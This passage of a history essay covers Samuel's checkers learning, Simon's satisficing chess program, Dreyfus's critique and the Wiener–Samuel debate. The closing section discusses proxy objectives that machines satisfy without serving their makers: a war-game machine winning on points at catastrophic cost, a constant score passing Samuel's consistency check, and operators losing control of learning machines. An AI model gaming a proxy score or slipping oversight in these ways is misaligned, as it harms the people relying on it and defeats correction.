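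A positive delta means that the position turned out better than the first score suggested, so the program gives more weight to features that contributed positively and less to those that contributed negatively. If delta is negative, the corrections go the other way. Samuel described the aim as making the score of the present position look like the score at the end of the most likely line of play. If a program did this perfectly, scoring a position directly would be as useful as searching to the end of the game. Researchers later developed the idea into temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the differences between its successive predictions.

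### One update, step by step

The program did not add a fixed amount to each weight. It kept a number for each feature, between −1 and 1, that recorded how well the sign of the feature had matched the sign of delta. Samuel called this a correlation coefficient. After each usable delta, the program updated it as follows:

new correlation = old correlation + (±1 − old correlation) / N

The 1 is positive if the signs agree and negative if they disagree. N depends on how many times the feature has been in use. It starts at 16, rises to 32, 64 and 128, and stops at 256.

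Suppose Alpha scored a position at +4 and the later search gives +10, so delta is +6. Undenied mobility contributed +2 to the first score, so its sign agrees with delta's. If the term's correlation was 0.20 and N is 16, the new correlation is 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25. A disagreement would have lowered it to 0.125. At N = 256, the same agreement would have raised the correlation by only about 0.003.

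The program then turned the correlations into weights, giving the maximum weight to the feature with the largest correlation and less to the others. According to Samuel's text, if the ratio between two correlations was at least *n* but less than *n* + 1, the ratio between their weights was 2^*n*. If the largest correlation is 0.60, it was exactly 3 times the example feature's correlation before the update, so the leading feature had eight times the example feature's weight. The ratio is now 0.60/0.25 = 2.4, so the leading feature has four times the weight, and a single agreement has doubled the example feature's weight relative to the leading feature's. If a correlation became negative, the program reversed the sign of the feature's weight.

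The weights Samuel lists after 42 training games do not quite fit this rule. The top feature, a combination of undenied mobility and center control, had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18. King center control came next, with 0.40 and 2^16. The rule would make the first weight twice the second, but it was four times as large. Throughout the list, the exponent is about 40 times the correlation. The program apparently spread the weights much more widely than his text suggests, so that a feature with less than half the top feature's correlation hardly counted.

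The program ignored very small deltas. It doubled the corrections if delta included a change in the balance of pieces, and quadrupled them if delta was so large that a win or loss was almost certain. After each move, it also put a mark against the active feature with the lowest correlation. A feature with eight marks moved to the back of the reserve list, and the feature at the front took its place. On average, a discarded feature would get another chance after 176 moves.

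### What Samuel fixed by hand

The program never changed the weight of the piece advantage. Samuel described this term as one of the instructions that define the machine's task. If he reversed its sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at giving them away. The learning procedure cannot detect that this is the wrong game. In a later reply to Wiener, Samuel argued that such machines only carry out their makers' intentions.

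The fixed term also closes a loophole that Samuel points out in his note 18. Alpha's test is whether an earlier score matches a later one, so a score that never changes always passes, even if it has nothing to do with checkers. If the program counted the squares on the board, the score would be 64 before and after every move. Delta would always be zero and the program would never find anything to correct, although the score would be useless for choosing moves.

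Because the score includes the piece advantage, it must change when one side gains material. An earlier score can match the later one only if the other features help predict the gain, so the learned features become, in part, a forecast of who will win pieces. Forecasting this is sensible in checkers, but Samuel chose it, and the program could not discover that some other sign of success was better.

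Samuel also wrote the list of features. He wanted the program to invent its own but found no satisfactory way, and he could not define some of the concepts that experts seemed to use. One useful feature, a measure of how far the pieces are spread from a diagonal of the board, had little to do with ordinary checkers theory, and he found it more or less by accident. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported no progress on getting the program to invent features. The best players in the world had advised him, but they could not explain their knowledge in terms he could program.

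### Two series of 28 games

Samuel started the first test with 16 arbitrarily chosen features, all with equal weights.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | improving steadily, but still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | "tricky but beatable," according to some fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

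Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. These totals are a poor measure of progress, because Beta received Alpha's polynomial after every Alpha win. Alpha's opponent therefore kept improving, and Alpha had its worst results when Samuel thought the play was best. The opinions of people who watched or played against the program are better evidence of learning, although Samuel did not measure them systematically.

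The weights were also unstable. At least 20 features ranked first at some point, and two of them returned to first place with their signs reversed. Samuel identified several causes and changed the program before the next series.

A positive delta might only mean that the opponent had played badly, in which case Alpha would reward features for a success they had not caused. Samuel therefore made the corrections smaller when delta was positive by applying them only to features that had opposed the overall score. New features were also reaching the top on too little evidence, so he introduced one every 32 moves instead of every eight.

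Deciding which position deserved credit for a success was harder. In checkers, a player may prepare for several moves and then win material with a jump. Delta was often too small to count during the preparation, so the program gave all the credit to the position just before the jump. Samuel had the program keep comparing the current score with an older one until the difference was large enough to use, and then apply the correction to the older position. He admitted that this could place the credit too early instead of too late.

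In an earlier version, the weights had swung back and forth for another reason. The program changed its weights between calculating the two scores it compared, so delta partly measured the effect of those changes. Samuel likened the swings to those of an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. He eliminated the swings by having the program recalculate the older score with the new weights.

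In the second series, Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The program detected after 13 or 14 games that many of its features had started with the wrong signs, and the weights began to settle after 31 or 32. Samuel warned that the results of the two series are not strictly comparable. In this series, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta took over its polynomial, and a programming error also stopped the transfer for part of the series. Alpha therefore played more of its games against an outdated opponent, which could account for some of the extra wins. The smoother weights are stronger evidence than the win count that the changes worked.

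Generalization and rote learning produced very different players. The generalization program, which adjusted its weights, soon played a good middle game but had weak openings. After 28 games, it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king was in a corner where it could shuttle between two squares. Samuel wanted to combine the two methods, but this was awkward because every change in the weights would make the stored scores out of date.

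Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in only eight or ten hours of play, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. This was remarkable in 1959, but the standard was modest because Samuel, by his own later account, was not a very good checkers player.

### Signature tables and learning from books

A scoring polynomial adds up its features separately, so control of the back row earns the same credit no matter what is happening in the center. Samuel regarded this as one of the program's main defects, and by 1967 he had replaced the sum with what he called signature tables. Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, had proposed the first successful version of these tables.

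A signature table stores a separate score for each combination of feature values. For example, five features might each equal +1 if one side is ahead, −1 if the other is, and 0 if they are level. The table then has 3^5, or 243, entries, and the program looks up the one that matches the board. Control of the back row can therefore be worth a great deal in one combination and almost nothing in another.

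A single table covering every combination of feature values would be impossibly large, so Samuel arranged smaller tables in three layers. In one version, nine tables each took three of the 27 features. Their outputs went into three more tables, and a final table combined theirs into a score. The tables had 1,663 entries, compared with 27 weights in a polynomial with the same features, and the program had a separate set of tables for each of six phases of the game.

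Samuel also changed how the program learned, by recording about 250,000 positions from master games and having the program compare its preferred move with the master's. If there were nine legal moves, the combinations that followed the master's move received eight points in their favor, and those that followed each of the other eight moves received one point against. Each combination's table entry was its points in favor minus its points against, divided by the total. This method could process 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with about one in actual play. It did not use delta, because the program was now imitating masters. The method assumes that the master's move is the only good one, which Samuel acknowledged may not be true.

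Samuel tested the tables and a polynomial on the same book moves. He used the measure C, but counted moves the program rated equal to the book move as rated higher. The program looked only one ply ahead unless a jump was pending.

| Book moves analyzed | C with signature tables | C with polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 173,091 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

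A value of 0.48 means that the program rated about 74 percent of the alternatives below the book move, while 0.26 means about 63 percent. The polynomial stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, but the tables kept improving for more than 100,000 moves after that. These results support Samuel's view that combinations of features matter. But the value measures agreement with masters before any real search, and a program that agrees more often might still make a few disastrous moves.

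In a separate test on 895 positions, the tables ranked the book move first 38 percent of the time and second another 26 percent. Samuel assumed that many positions have two equally good moves, so he added these figures and estimated that the program would choose an acceptable move 64 percent of the time without looking ahead. Looking ahead improved its play considerably. By then, the program also used alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

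The tables needed much more evidence than a polynomial did, because the program had to learn a value for every entry. After 100,000 positions, some combinations had still never occurred. Samuel filled the gaps by estimating from similar entries, but play remained erratic until the program had processed a fairly large number of positions. Larger tables could represent more complicated relationships, but they took longer to fill.

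### Results against human players

The program's most famous success was its 1962 win against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose later program Chinook could check the moves. Samuel arranged the contest because the editors of a book on artificial intelligence wanted to print the program's best game. IBM described Nealey as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players, but he did not win the state title until 1966 and had not played in the main national events.

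According to Chinook's analysis, the game was even until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let the program make a king without getting anything in return. The program later weakened its own back row, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. He nevertheless wrote that the machine had played a perfect ending. The game shows that the program could beat a competent player who made a serious mistake, but it is weak evidence that the program played at master level.

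Nealey won the six-game rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. The program then lost all eight of its games against Walter Hellman, the world champion, and Derek Oldbury, his challenger. Schaeffer dates these games to 1966, but Samuel dates the four that Hellman won by mail to 1965 and adds that a hurried game played in person ended in a draw. The program used a polynomial with 20 features against Hellman, so its losses to him do not show how well the signature tables would have done. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice.

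Despite these defeats, the publicity from 1962 left many people believing that checkers was a finished problem, and researchers largely ignored the game for over 25 years. According to the University of Alberta page, Schaeffer asked a Canadian official in 1992 why the government's research council had refused to fund his work on checkers. The official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

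Samuel had become much less confident by then. In an unpublished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), he wrote that his hopes for the signature tables "were never realized." Even players who were not masters learned to lead the program into positions it handled very badly. He did not see how to fix this at the time and had other work to do, so he abandoned the project.

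Samuel now thought the learning procedure was crude. Whenever a score was wrong, the program credited or blamed all its features more or less indiscriminately, and relied on many corrections to move the weights in the right direction on average. He called the resulting improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of any essential merit in the method. People also learn from teachers who explain their reasons, but his program had no way to do this. Experts had struggled to explain why a move was good, so he proposed asking them why the moves they rejected were bad. There are usually more bad moves to ask about, and the reasons are often obvious.

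This judgment seems a little harsh, since the learning procedure found useful weights without anyone supplying them and corrected the signs of many features that had started out wrong. But it could use only the features Samuel had given it, and neither the signature tables nor 250,000 positions from master games made up for the knowledge those features left out.

On April 29, 2007, the University of Alberta announced that its researchers had solved checkers, proving that the game is a draw if both players make the best moves from the standard starting position. They had used dozens of computers on the problem for most of the time since 1989.

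## Newell, Shaw and Simon: take the first move that is good enough

Samuel's program learned its own weights, but like Shannon's, it played the move with the best score. Herbert Simon, who taught at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and advised the RAND Corporation, doubted that a player with limited time should look for the best move. He published his argument, which was about choice in general, three years before the chess program he wrote with Newell and Shaw.

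### A chooser with limited time and knowledge

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticizes the "economic man" of economic theory, who knows his options, has stable preferences and can calculate which option ranks highest. To choose this way, a person must give every possible outcome a definite value and know what each option will lead to, or at least how likely each outcome is. Simon lists minimax among the rules that make such demands. He saw no evidence that people do these calculations when a choice is at all complicated.

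Simon proposed a much simpler scale with only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, separated by the chooser's aspiration level. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Economists now call this satisficing. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, contrasts it with maximizing.

Chess was one of Simon's examples. Suppose White is about to make the 20th move and can recognize some positions as clearly won. White picks a move that might lead to one of them by the 30th move, and then examines Black's replies. If White can reach a clearly won position against every reply, White plays the move. Otherwise White tries another. White never has to decide which of two winning positions is better, so the evaluation can be cruder than a numerical score. It only needs to detect when a position has changed from won to drawn or lost.

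Simon tried this method on two middle-game positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10^24 lines of play, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. He did not report how good the resulting moves were, so the figure measures only how much work the method saves.

The aspiration level can change with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a chooser who keeps failing to find a satisfactory option will eventually accept something. A chooser can also respond to failure by looking for more options, and Simon described choosers who rely more on this response as more persistent.

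Some choices involve several values with no common unit. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is. He can find an acceptable job by setting a minimum for each, but to find the best one he would need to know how much salary a better climate is worth. Shannon's formula requires exchange rates like this, such as his rough estimate that ten legal moves are worth one pawn. The lack of a common unit is perhaps the strongest part of Simon's case, because a program that maximizes a total depends on every exchange rate in it, including those that nobody knows how to set.

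### Separate goals in place of a total

From the autumn of 1955, Allen Newell used computer simulation mainly to study the human mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024). The chess program he wrote with Shaw and Simon was part of this work. They wanted to know how a player who can examine very little of the game tree still chooses sensible moves.

The program had separate goals, such as king safety, material and center control. Their 1958 paper describes how it chose a move.

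- The program examines the position and lists the goals that matter in it, with the most important first.
- Each goal has a move generator, which proposes moves that serve that goal. The center-control generator might propose advancing the queen's pawn two squares, and the material generator might propose moving a threatened piece to safety.
- The program analyzes each proposed move from the viewpoint of every goal on the list, including those that did not propose it. For this, each goal has another generator, which supplies the continuations that could affect it.
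- The analysis follows these continuations until the position is quiet as far as every goal is concerned. Each goal then judges the result, and the program carries the judgments back by minimax.
- The program compares the move's value with an acceptance level, and plays the first move that reaches it.

The move generators propose moves that serve a goal, and the analysis checks each proposed move for reasons to reject it. Advancing the queen's pawn serves center control, but if it would lose the pawn, the program rejects the move because it fails on material. The program never considers a move that serves none of its goals. Shannon's type B filter also discards moves before analyzing them, but it gives every move a single number for how forceful or useful it looks.

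The program keeps its evaluations for each goal in a list, in order of importance, instead of adding them together. It compares two lists as one would alphabetize words, starting with the most important goal and moving to the next only if there is a tie. For example, suppose material ranks above center control. A move that wins a pawn but gives up the center beats a move that keeps material level and gains the center. If both moves keep material level, the one with better center control ranks higher.

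With this method, a programmer doesn't have to decide how many central squares a pawn is worth, and can add a new goal without adjusting a set of weights. But no advantage in the center can make up for a lost pawn, although good players sometimes make that trade. A weighted sum can represent it, even if the weights are rough.

### Three moves and an acceptance level

The program stops searching when it finds a move that meets its acceptance level. Suppose, for simplicity, that each move's value is a single number, the level is 6, and the generators propose moves worth 4, 7 and 9, in that order. The program analyzes the first move and rejects it because 4 is below the level. It then analyzes the second and plays it because 7 is above the level, without analyzing the third. A maximizer would analyze all three and play the one worth 9.

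The result depends on the level and on the order in which the moves arrive:

| Order of moves | Acceptance level | Moves analyzed | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 7, 9 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 9, 4, 7 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 4, 7, 9 | 10 | 3 | none is acceptable |

With a level of 6, a program whose generators propose the best move first does as well as the maximizer with a third of the work. Much of the program's chess knowledge is therefore in its generators and their order. If the level is too high, as in the last row, the program does as much work as the maximizer and still needs another rule for choosing a move, such as lowering the level or playing the best move it found.

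Skipping one move out of three saves substantial time, because analyzing a move means exploring a tree of replies, and the program already took more than an hour on each move it played. Newell, Shaw and Simon also described a stricter way to choose, in which the program looks for an acceptable move that serves two goals at once.

### How chess masters search

The best evidence that people play chess without examining many positions came from Adriaan de Groot. According to KWABC's short biography, *Adrianus Dingeman de Groot*, he began studying how chess players think at the AVRO tournament of 1938 and turned the work into a dissertation in 1946. The dissertation later appeared in English as *Thought and Choice in Chess*. De Groot showed players a position and asked them to describe their analysis aloud while choosing a move. He could then count the lines of play they mentioned and measure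 how far they followed each one.

In the case Shannon cites, the master's 44 positions belonged to 16 variations. The shortest was a single move by Black, and the longest had five moves by Black and four by White.

A 1973 paper by William Chase and Simon, quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, reports that De Groot could not distinguish masters from weaker players by how many moves they considered or how deeply they searched. Masters did find the promising moves faster. De Groot remarked that Max Euwe, the former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it briefly.

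These results support the use of selective move generators, but they are weaker evidence for satisficing. A master who examines 16 variations is being selective whether he stops at the first good one or compares all 16 and plays the best, but only stopping at the first good one is satisficing. Shannon used the same case to argue for his type B program, which selects a few moves and then maximizes. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether masters stop searching when they find a good move, even with time left on the clock. Simon pointed out that a player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. But no move can be better than a forced win, so a maximizer could stop there too.

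### Dreyfus: players narrow in before they calculate

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), agreed that masters examine few moves but denied that Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained how they manage this. He began with a player's spoken analysis that Simon had quoted. The player notices that one of the opponent's rooks is undefended, then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with the queen and take the rook.

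Dreyfus called the first part "zeroing in" and the second part "counting out," which means working through possible moves one by one. The rook caught the player's attention, and he started calculating from there. He had not described checking each enemy piece to see whether anything defended it. Dreyfus argued that programs could count out but had nothing like zeroing in.

Simon could reply that the player did check the pieces one by one, but quickly and unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this reply created a dilemma. If unconscious checking is fast and accurate, the player should let it continue until the best move appears, rather than switch to slow conscious calculation. If it is not accurate, there is no reason to do the same thing consciously.

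He suggested that the whole board influences what a player notices, even when the player doesn't examine each part. He compared this to a ticking clock that a person notices only when it stops. In chess, pieces at the edge of a player's attention can make one area of the board look weak or promising, and the player then calculates in that area.

Dreyfus was right that the program's generators did not solve this problem. As he pointed out, any rule for discarding moves either risks losing a good one or leaves too many to examine. Sacrificing a queen, for example, is usually a blunder but occasionally wins the game. In 1955 Newell suggested that a machine should search for such sacrifices now and then, at random. Dreyfus objected that it should search for them when the position makes them relevant, but nobody had written rules for identifying such positions.

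The dilemma about unconscious counting is less convincing. A quick process may be good at suggesting moves but bad at checking them, so a player could sensibly use it to find a short list and then calculate slowly to avoid mistakes. The fact that players zero in also doesn't show that a program can't. Shannon suggested a program based on standard situations that was meant to do something similar.

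Dreyfus also claimed that programs fail at games in which a player must be aware of the whole position to keep the search manageable. The best human players later lost to programs that examined nearly every move, so a machine can play strong chess without searching as people do. His description of human players may still be correct.

### The program's weak record

Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program played weakly, so it was poor evidence for satisficing. Dreyfus reports that it played poor but legal chess in its few recorded games, and that in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Its builders had said in 1958 that it was good in the opening, but that they had not fully debugged it and could not say much about its behavior. They later rated it about as mediocre as the Los Alamos and IBM programs.

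Simon had been far more optimistic, predicting in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it from competing. Dreyfus enjoyed the contrast, and his paper attacks a field he thought had stagnated. But the loss to the child and the builders' own rating are hard to dismiss.

They do not show that the acceptance level caused the program's poor play. A program can also play badly because it lacks an important goal, its generators miss good moves, or its analysis contains errors. A maximizer with the same generators would have had all these faults. A fair test would run the program twice on the same positions, once stopping at the first acceptable move and once analyzing every proposed move. The Los Alamos and IBM programs both maximized and played no better, which suggests that all three suffered from shallow knowledge and slow computers.

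Simon seems to have had more success with a narrower problem. In 1962 he described a program that found difficult combinations leading to checkmate. Dreyfus complained that it handled only attacks in which one side keeps giving check, which leaves few moves to consider. Satisficing also works best on this kind of problem, because checkmate is a clear level to reach and the program can detect it without a rough score.

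In most middle-game positions, neither player can find a forced mate or even a clearly won position. A program then needs another standard for a good enough move, such as keeping material even while improving its control of the center, and a way to judge whether a move meets it. Satisficing therefore still needs an evaluation function. The function can be coarser, but the program will accept a bad move if the function wrongly rates it as good enough.

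### Is satisficing just a cheap way to maximize?

Another objection comes from an example in the appendix to Simon's own paper. A seller receives offers for a house over several days and must accept or refuse each day's offer before seeing the next. Each day he sets an acceptance price and sells if an offer exceeds it.

Suppose he has three days and must accept whatever he is offered on the third. Each day he gets one offer, which is equally likely to be $10,000, $16,000 or $19,000. He can find the best acceptance prices by working backward, as with the pile of sticks.

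- If he reaches the third day, he will receive $15,000 on average.
- On the second day, he should therefore accept $16,000 or $19,000 and refuse $10,000. Refusing is worth $15,000, so his average from this point is (15,000 + 16,000 + 19,000) / 3, or about $16,667.
- On the first day, he should accept only $19,000, because both lower offers are worth less than waiting. His average over the whole sale is (16,667 + 16,667 + 19,000) / 3, or about $17,444.

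Simon proved that the best acceptance price on any day equals the average price the seller can expect if he refuses and continues to choose well. In the example, the seller refuses $16,000 on the first day but would accept it on the second. He satisfices by always taking the first acceptable offer, and he also maximizes, because no other rule would give him a higher average price.

Something similar is true in chess, although a move that the program passes over remains available, and continuing the search mainly uses up time. Take the moves worth 4, 7 and 9 again, this time arriving in random order. On average, a program with a level of 6 will analyze 4/3 moves and play a move worth 8. A maximizer analyzes all three and plays the move worth 9, so it gains one point for an average of 5/3 more analyses. If each analysis uses time worth more than 0.6 points, the program that stops early does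 better. A program could also take its level from the present position, by accepting any move that leaves it no worse off on its important goals. This requires almost no calculation, and could be a substitute for maximizing when analysis is slow.

Simon agreed that one could calculate how persistent a chooser ought to be if the costs and benefits of searching were measurable in the same units. But his central argument was that choosers generally do not know these costs. To calculate the best acceptance price, the seller needs almost complete information about the chances of every later offer. A seller without this information starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. A chess program is in a similar position, because it cannot determine what a move is worth without analyzing it. So although a well-chosen level can produce the same behavior as maximizing with search costs, it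 does not follow that the chooser could have found that level by maximizing.

Another reply, which does not depend on what the chooser knows, is that a stopping level changes what a machine does once it has found a good enough move. Suppose analysis took no time. A program that had stopped only to save time would now examine all three moves and play the one worth 9. A program with a fixed level of 6 would still stop at the move worth 7 if the moves came in the original order. A faster computer would let it move sooner but would not change its choice.

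This difference disappears if the aspiration level rises. Simon's level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, and a faster computer makes them easier to find. Over many games, the level might climb from 6 to 8, and the program would then reject the move worth 7 and keep searching until it found the one worth 9. Satisficing is clearly distinct from maximizing only if something keeps the level from rising whenever search becomes faster.

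Even a fixed level puts no upper limit on the score. If the program examines the move scored 9 first, it plays that move, just as it would have played the move scored 7. The level limits how long the program searches, and it affects the score only through the moves the program never examines. If analysis took no time or effort, a chess player would have little reason to limit the search, since finding a better move does no harm.

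## Wiener and Samuel: does a machine that plays for points serve its maker's purpose?

A program that stops at a good-enough score depends on its scoring rule as much as one that looks for the best score, so in both cases somebody has to find a rule that gives high scores to what people want. Norbert Wiener thought that mistakes in such rules would become dangerous once machines could learn and did more than play games. He argued this in a lecture in Chicago on December 27, 1959, five months after Samuel's checkers paper appeared. The journal *Science* published a version of the lecture in May 1960 and Samuel's reply in September.

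### From checkers to war

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that a machine will not necessarily remain under its makers' control. Many people had concluded that it must, because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener's first reason for disagreeing was speed. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine can finish its work long before then, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver has time to react.

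He then turned to machines that already played games. The simplest kind chooses moves by a weighted score, as in Shannon's plan, and opponents soon notice that its style is rigid. A learning machine also stops from time to time to review past games, looks for the weights that best fit the won games rather than the lost ones, and continues with the new weights. Tricks that used to beat it may then stop working.

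This resembles the higher-level program Shannon had imagined more than the one Samuel wrote, which adjusted its weights mainly by comparing its own scores during a game. The difference does not affect Wiener's conclusion that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. As evidence, he reported that such a machine could beat its programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and that people who had played against these machines found them original.

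Checkers alone gives limited support for that conclusion. Samuel could no longer play as well as his program, but he could still read and change its weights or switch the machine off. Losing a game to a machine means losing control only if the machine's moves have effects outside the game, as they did in Wiener's next example.

Wiener thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch weapons in a push-button war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity, and weapons would change too quickly for the lessons to stay useful. Its builders would have to train it on war games, as armies train their officers. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including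 its survival.

Suppose each side has ten missile bases, and the war game gives a side one point for each enemy base it destroys and takes away one point for each base it loses. Keeping the peace scores 0. An all-out attack that destroys ten bases and loses eight scores +2, so a machine that plays for points attacks. It has applied the rules correctly, but the score does not count the people who live near the bases. If the designers had set the penalty at two points for each lost base, the same attack would have scored −6 and the machine would have kept the peace.

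After discussing the war game, Wiener argued that when a machine works out its own policy, its designers and operators lose an effective understanding of many of the steps behind its conclusions and of the purpose of some of its moves. They may then fail to foresee harm outside the game in time to prevent it. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand up because they do not feel the position of their bodies. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch and not know when to use it.

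His other example was a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory made 10,000 bottles a day and sold 7,000, it would have 540,000 left over after 180 days, although its production figures would have looked excellent.

Wiener's warning about purposes applies to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for people to interrupt. People who use such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is what they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." They can therefore avoid the danger either by getting the purpose right or by keeping the ability to step in.

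### Games have a clear winner, and much other work does not

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener approached game-playing machines through religion. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created. If God is all-powerful, the Devil cannot win and the contest means little. Wiener asked whether any creator can play a significant game against his own creature. Someone who builds a game-playing machine has limited powers and can lose to it, as Samuel had lost to his checkers program.

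According to Wiener, the checkers program beat Samuel rather consistently after a day or so of learning, until Samuel studied the game a little more and could win again. Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reported that the program "now consistently beats him." The two accounts may describe different periods or versions of the program.

The book also explains how a machine can change its play without anyone reprogramming it. Wiener imagined a program that gives command of the board a weight of 9, mobility 4 and number of pieces 4, and later changes these weights to 10, 3 and 2. Suppose one move gains one unit of command, and another gains one unit of mobility and two of pieces. With the old weights, the moves score 9 and 12, so the program plays the second. With the new weights, they score 10 and 7, so it plays the first. Because the weights depend on past games,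 the machine's opponents influence how it plays.

This kind of learning needs a clear test of success. Checkers and chess have one, since it is easy to tell who has won. Wiener contrasted them with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls are hedgehogs that unroll themselves and the Queen keeps changing the rules. A player cannot learn a successful policy there because nothing counts as success. Many activities people would like to automate fall between these cases, because people can judge whether the work is good but have trouble turning that judgment into formal rules.

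Translation is one of these. A good translation should give its readers the same impression that the original gives to people who know its language. This is difficult to measure, so Wiener suggested an easier test. One machine translates an English text into Danish, another translates it back, and someone who knows English checks that the result is equivalent to the original. He called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left the text in English would pass it, much as a score that never changed would have passed the test in Samuel's learning procedure.

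Both the article and the book compare machines to the magic in old stories, which grants exactly what people ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for £200 without specifying that his son must live, and the money arrives as compensation for the son's death in a factory accident. Similarly, a machine that plays a war game for victory would choose a winning move even if it exterminated the machine's own side, unless the programmer had included survival in the definition of victory.

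### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints a passage from Samuel's reply of September 16, 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie," does not work by magic, has no will and, apart from an occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He held that any intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that to believe otherwise, we would have to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

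The idea of subsidiary intentions lets Samuel answer the objection that nobody gave his checkers program the weights it learned. He wrote the procedure that produced them, and a record of the training would be enough to explain any large weight without supposing that the machine wanted anything. He also set the overall aim by fixing the sign of the piece advantage, and could have made the program learn to lose pieces by reversing it.

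Samuel applied the same reasoning to much more powerful machines. Burck reports that he expected programs to change their own rules, change how they made those changes, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he thought a person would first have to show them how, because someone must write the top-level rule however many levels of rules a program changes. Samuel acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He guessed that the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night.

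Some of his colleagues would have accepted the conclusion he considered absurd. According to Burck, Newell and Simon argued that people are no more or less determinate than computers, because genes program them at birth and experience programs them after that. On that view, human aims also have earlier causes, so tracing a machine's aims to its programmer does not show that they differ in kind from human ones.

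Samuel's reply is strongest against the idea that a machine might turn on its makers for purposes of its own. Wiener had invited this reading by comparing machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, and by writing that the machine takeover foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming closer. But his war machine and bottle factory cause harm by pursuing the aims that people gave them, which does not require a will.

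### Samuel's later comments

Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man." In March 1981 he drafted comments for P. R. Masani, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, on an earlier article of Wiener's. In these comments, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he called the article level-headed but wrote that Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation." He thought it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that computers had done much good.

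In the article that Samuel preferred, which he dated to 1952, Wiener gave a milder warning. He wrote that machines are dangerous because they embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings," not because they have "an independent will and purpose." He based this partly on the belief that computers would remain much less complex than the brain, and Samuel pointed out that the gap had narrowed. Yet in a draft dated a day after the first, Samuel (1981) added that Wiener's conclusion "is still valid." In another draft, he complained that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for human failings.

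The sentence Samuel endorsed is close to the argument he opposed. A war game with the wrong rules of victory and a factory that never stops making bottles are both human mistakes built into machines. Wiener also warned against people who avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by leaving it to a device that seems objective but that they cannot fully understand. Both men thought the fault would lie with people, but they disagreed about how much harm such faults could do.

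Samuel's evidence was that two decades had passed and computers had been useful. This counts against Wiener's gloomier remarks, but it is weak evidence about the learning machines that worried him most, because so few had been tried. In a draft of a talk, *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, Samuel (1983) complained that learning was still barely noticeable in artificial intelligence. He was embarrassed that a recent handbook still gave so much space to work from twenty years earlier, much of it his own.

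The dispute is easier to judge if we separate three questions: whether a machine can surprise its maker, whether an aim it derives is still the maker's, and whether anyone can step in before it does harm.

### Can the machine surprise its maker?

A program can surprise its maker even if Samuel's reply is right, because people may not know everything that follows from what they put into a machine. Samuel's instructions and the games the program played determined every weight it learned, but he had to run the program to find out what the weights would be. The rules of chess likewise determine the value of the opening position, which is still unknown.

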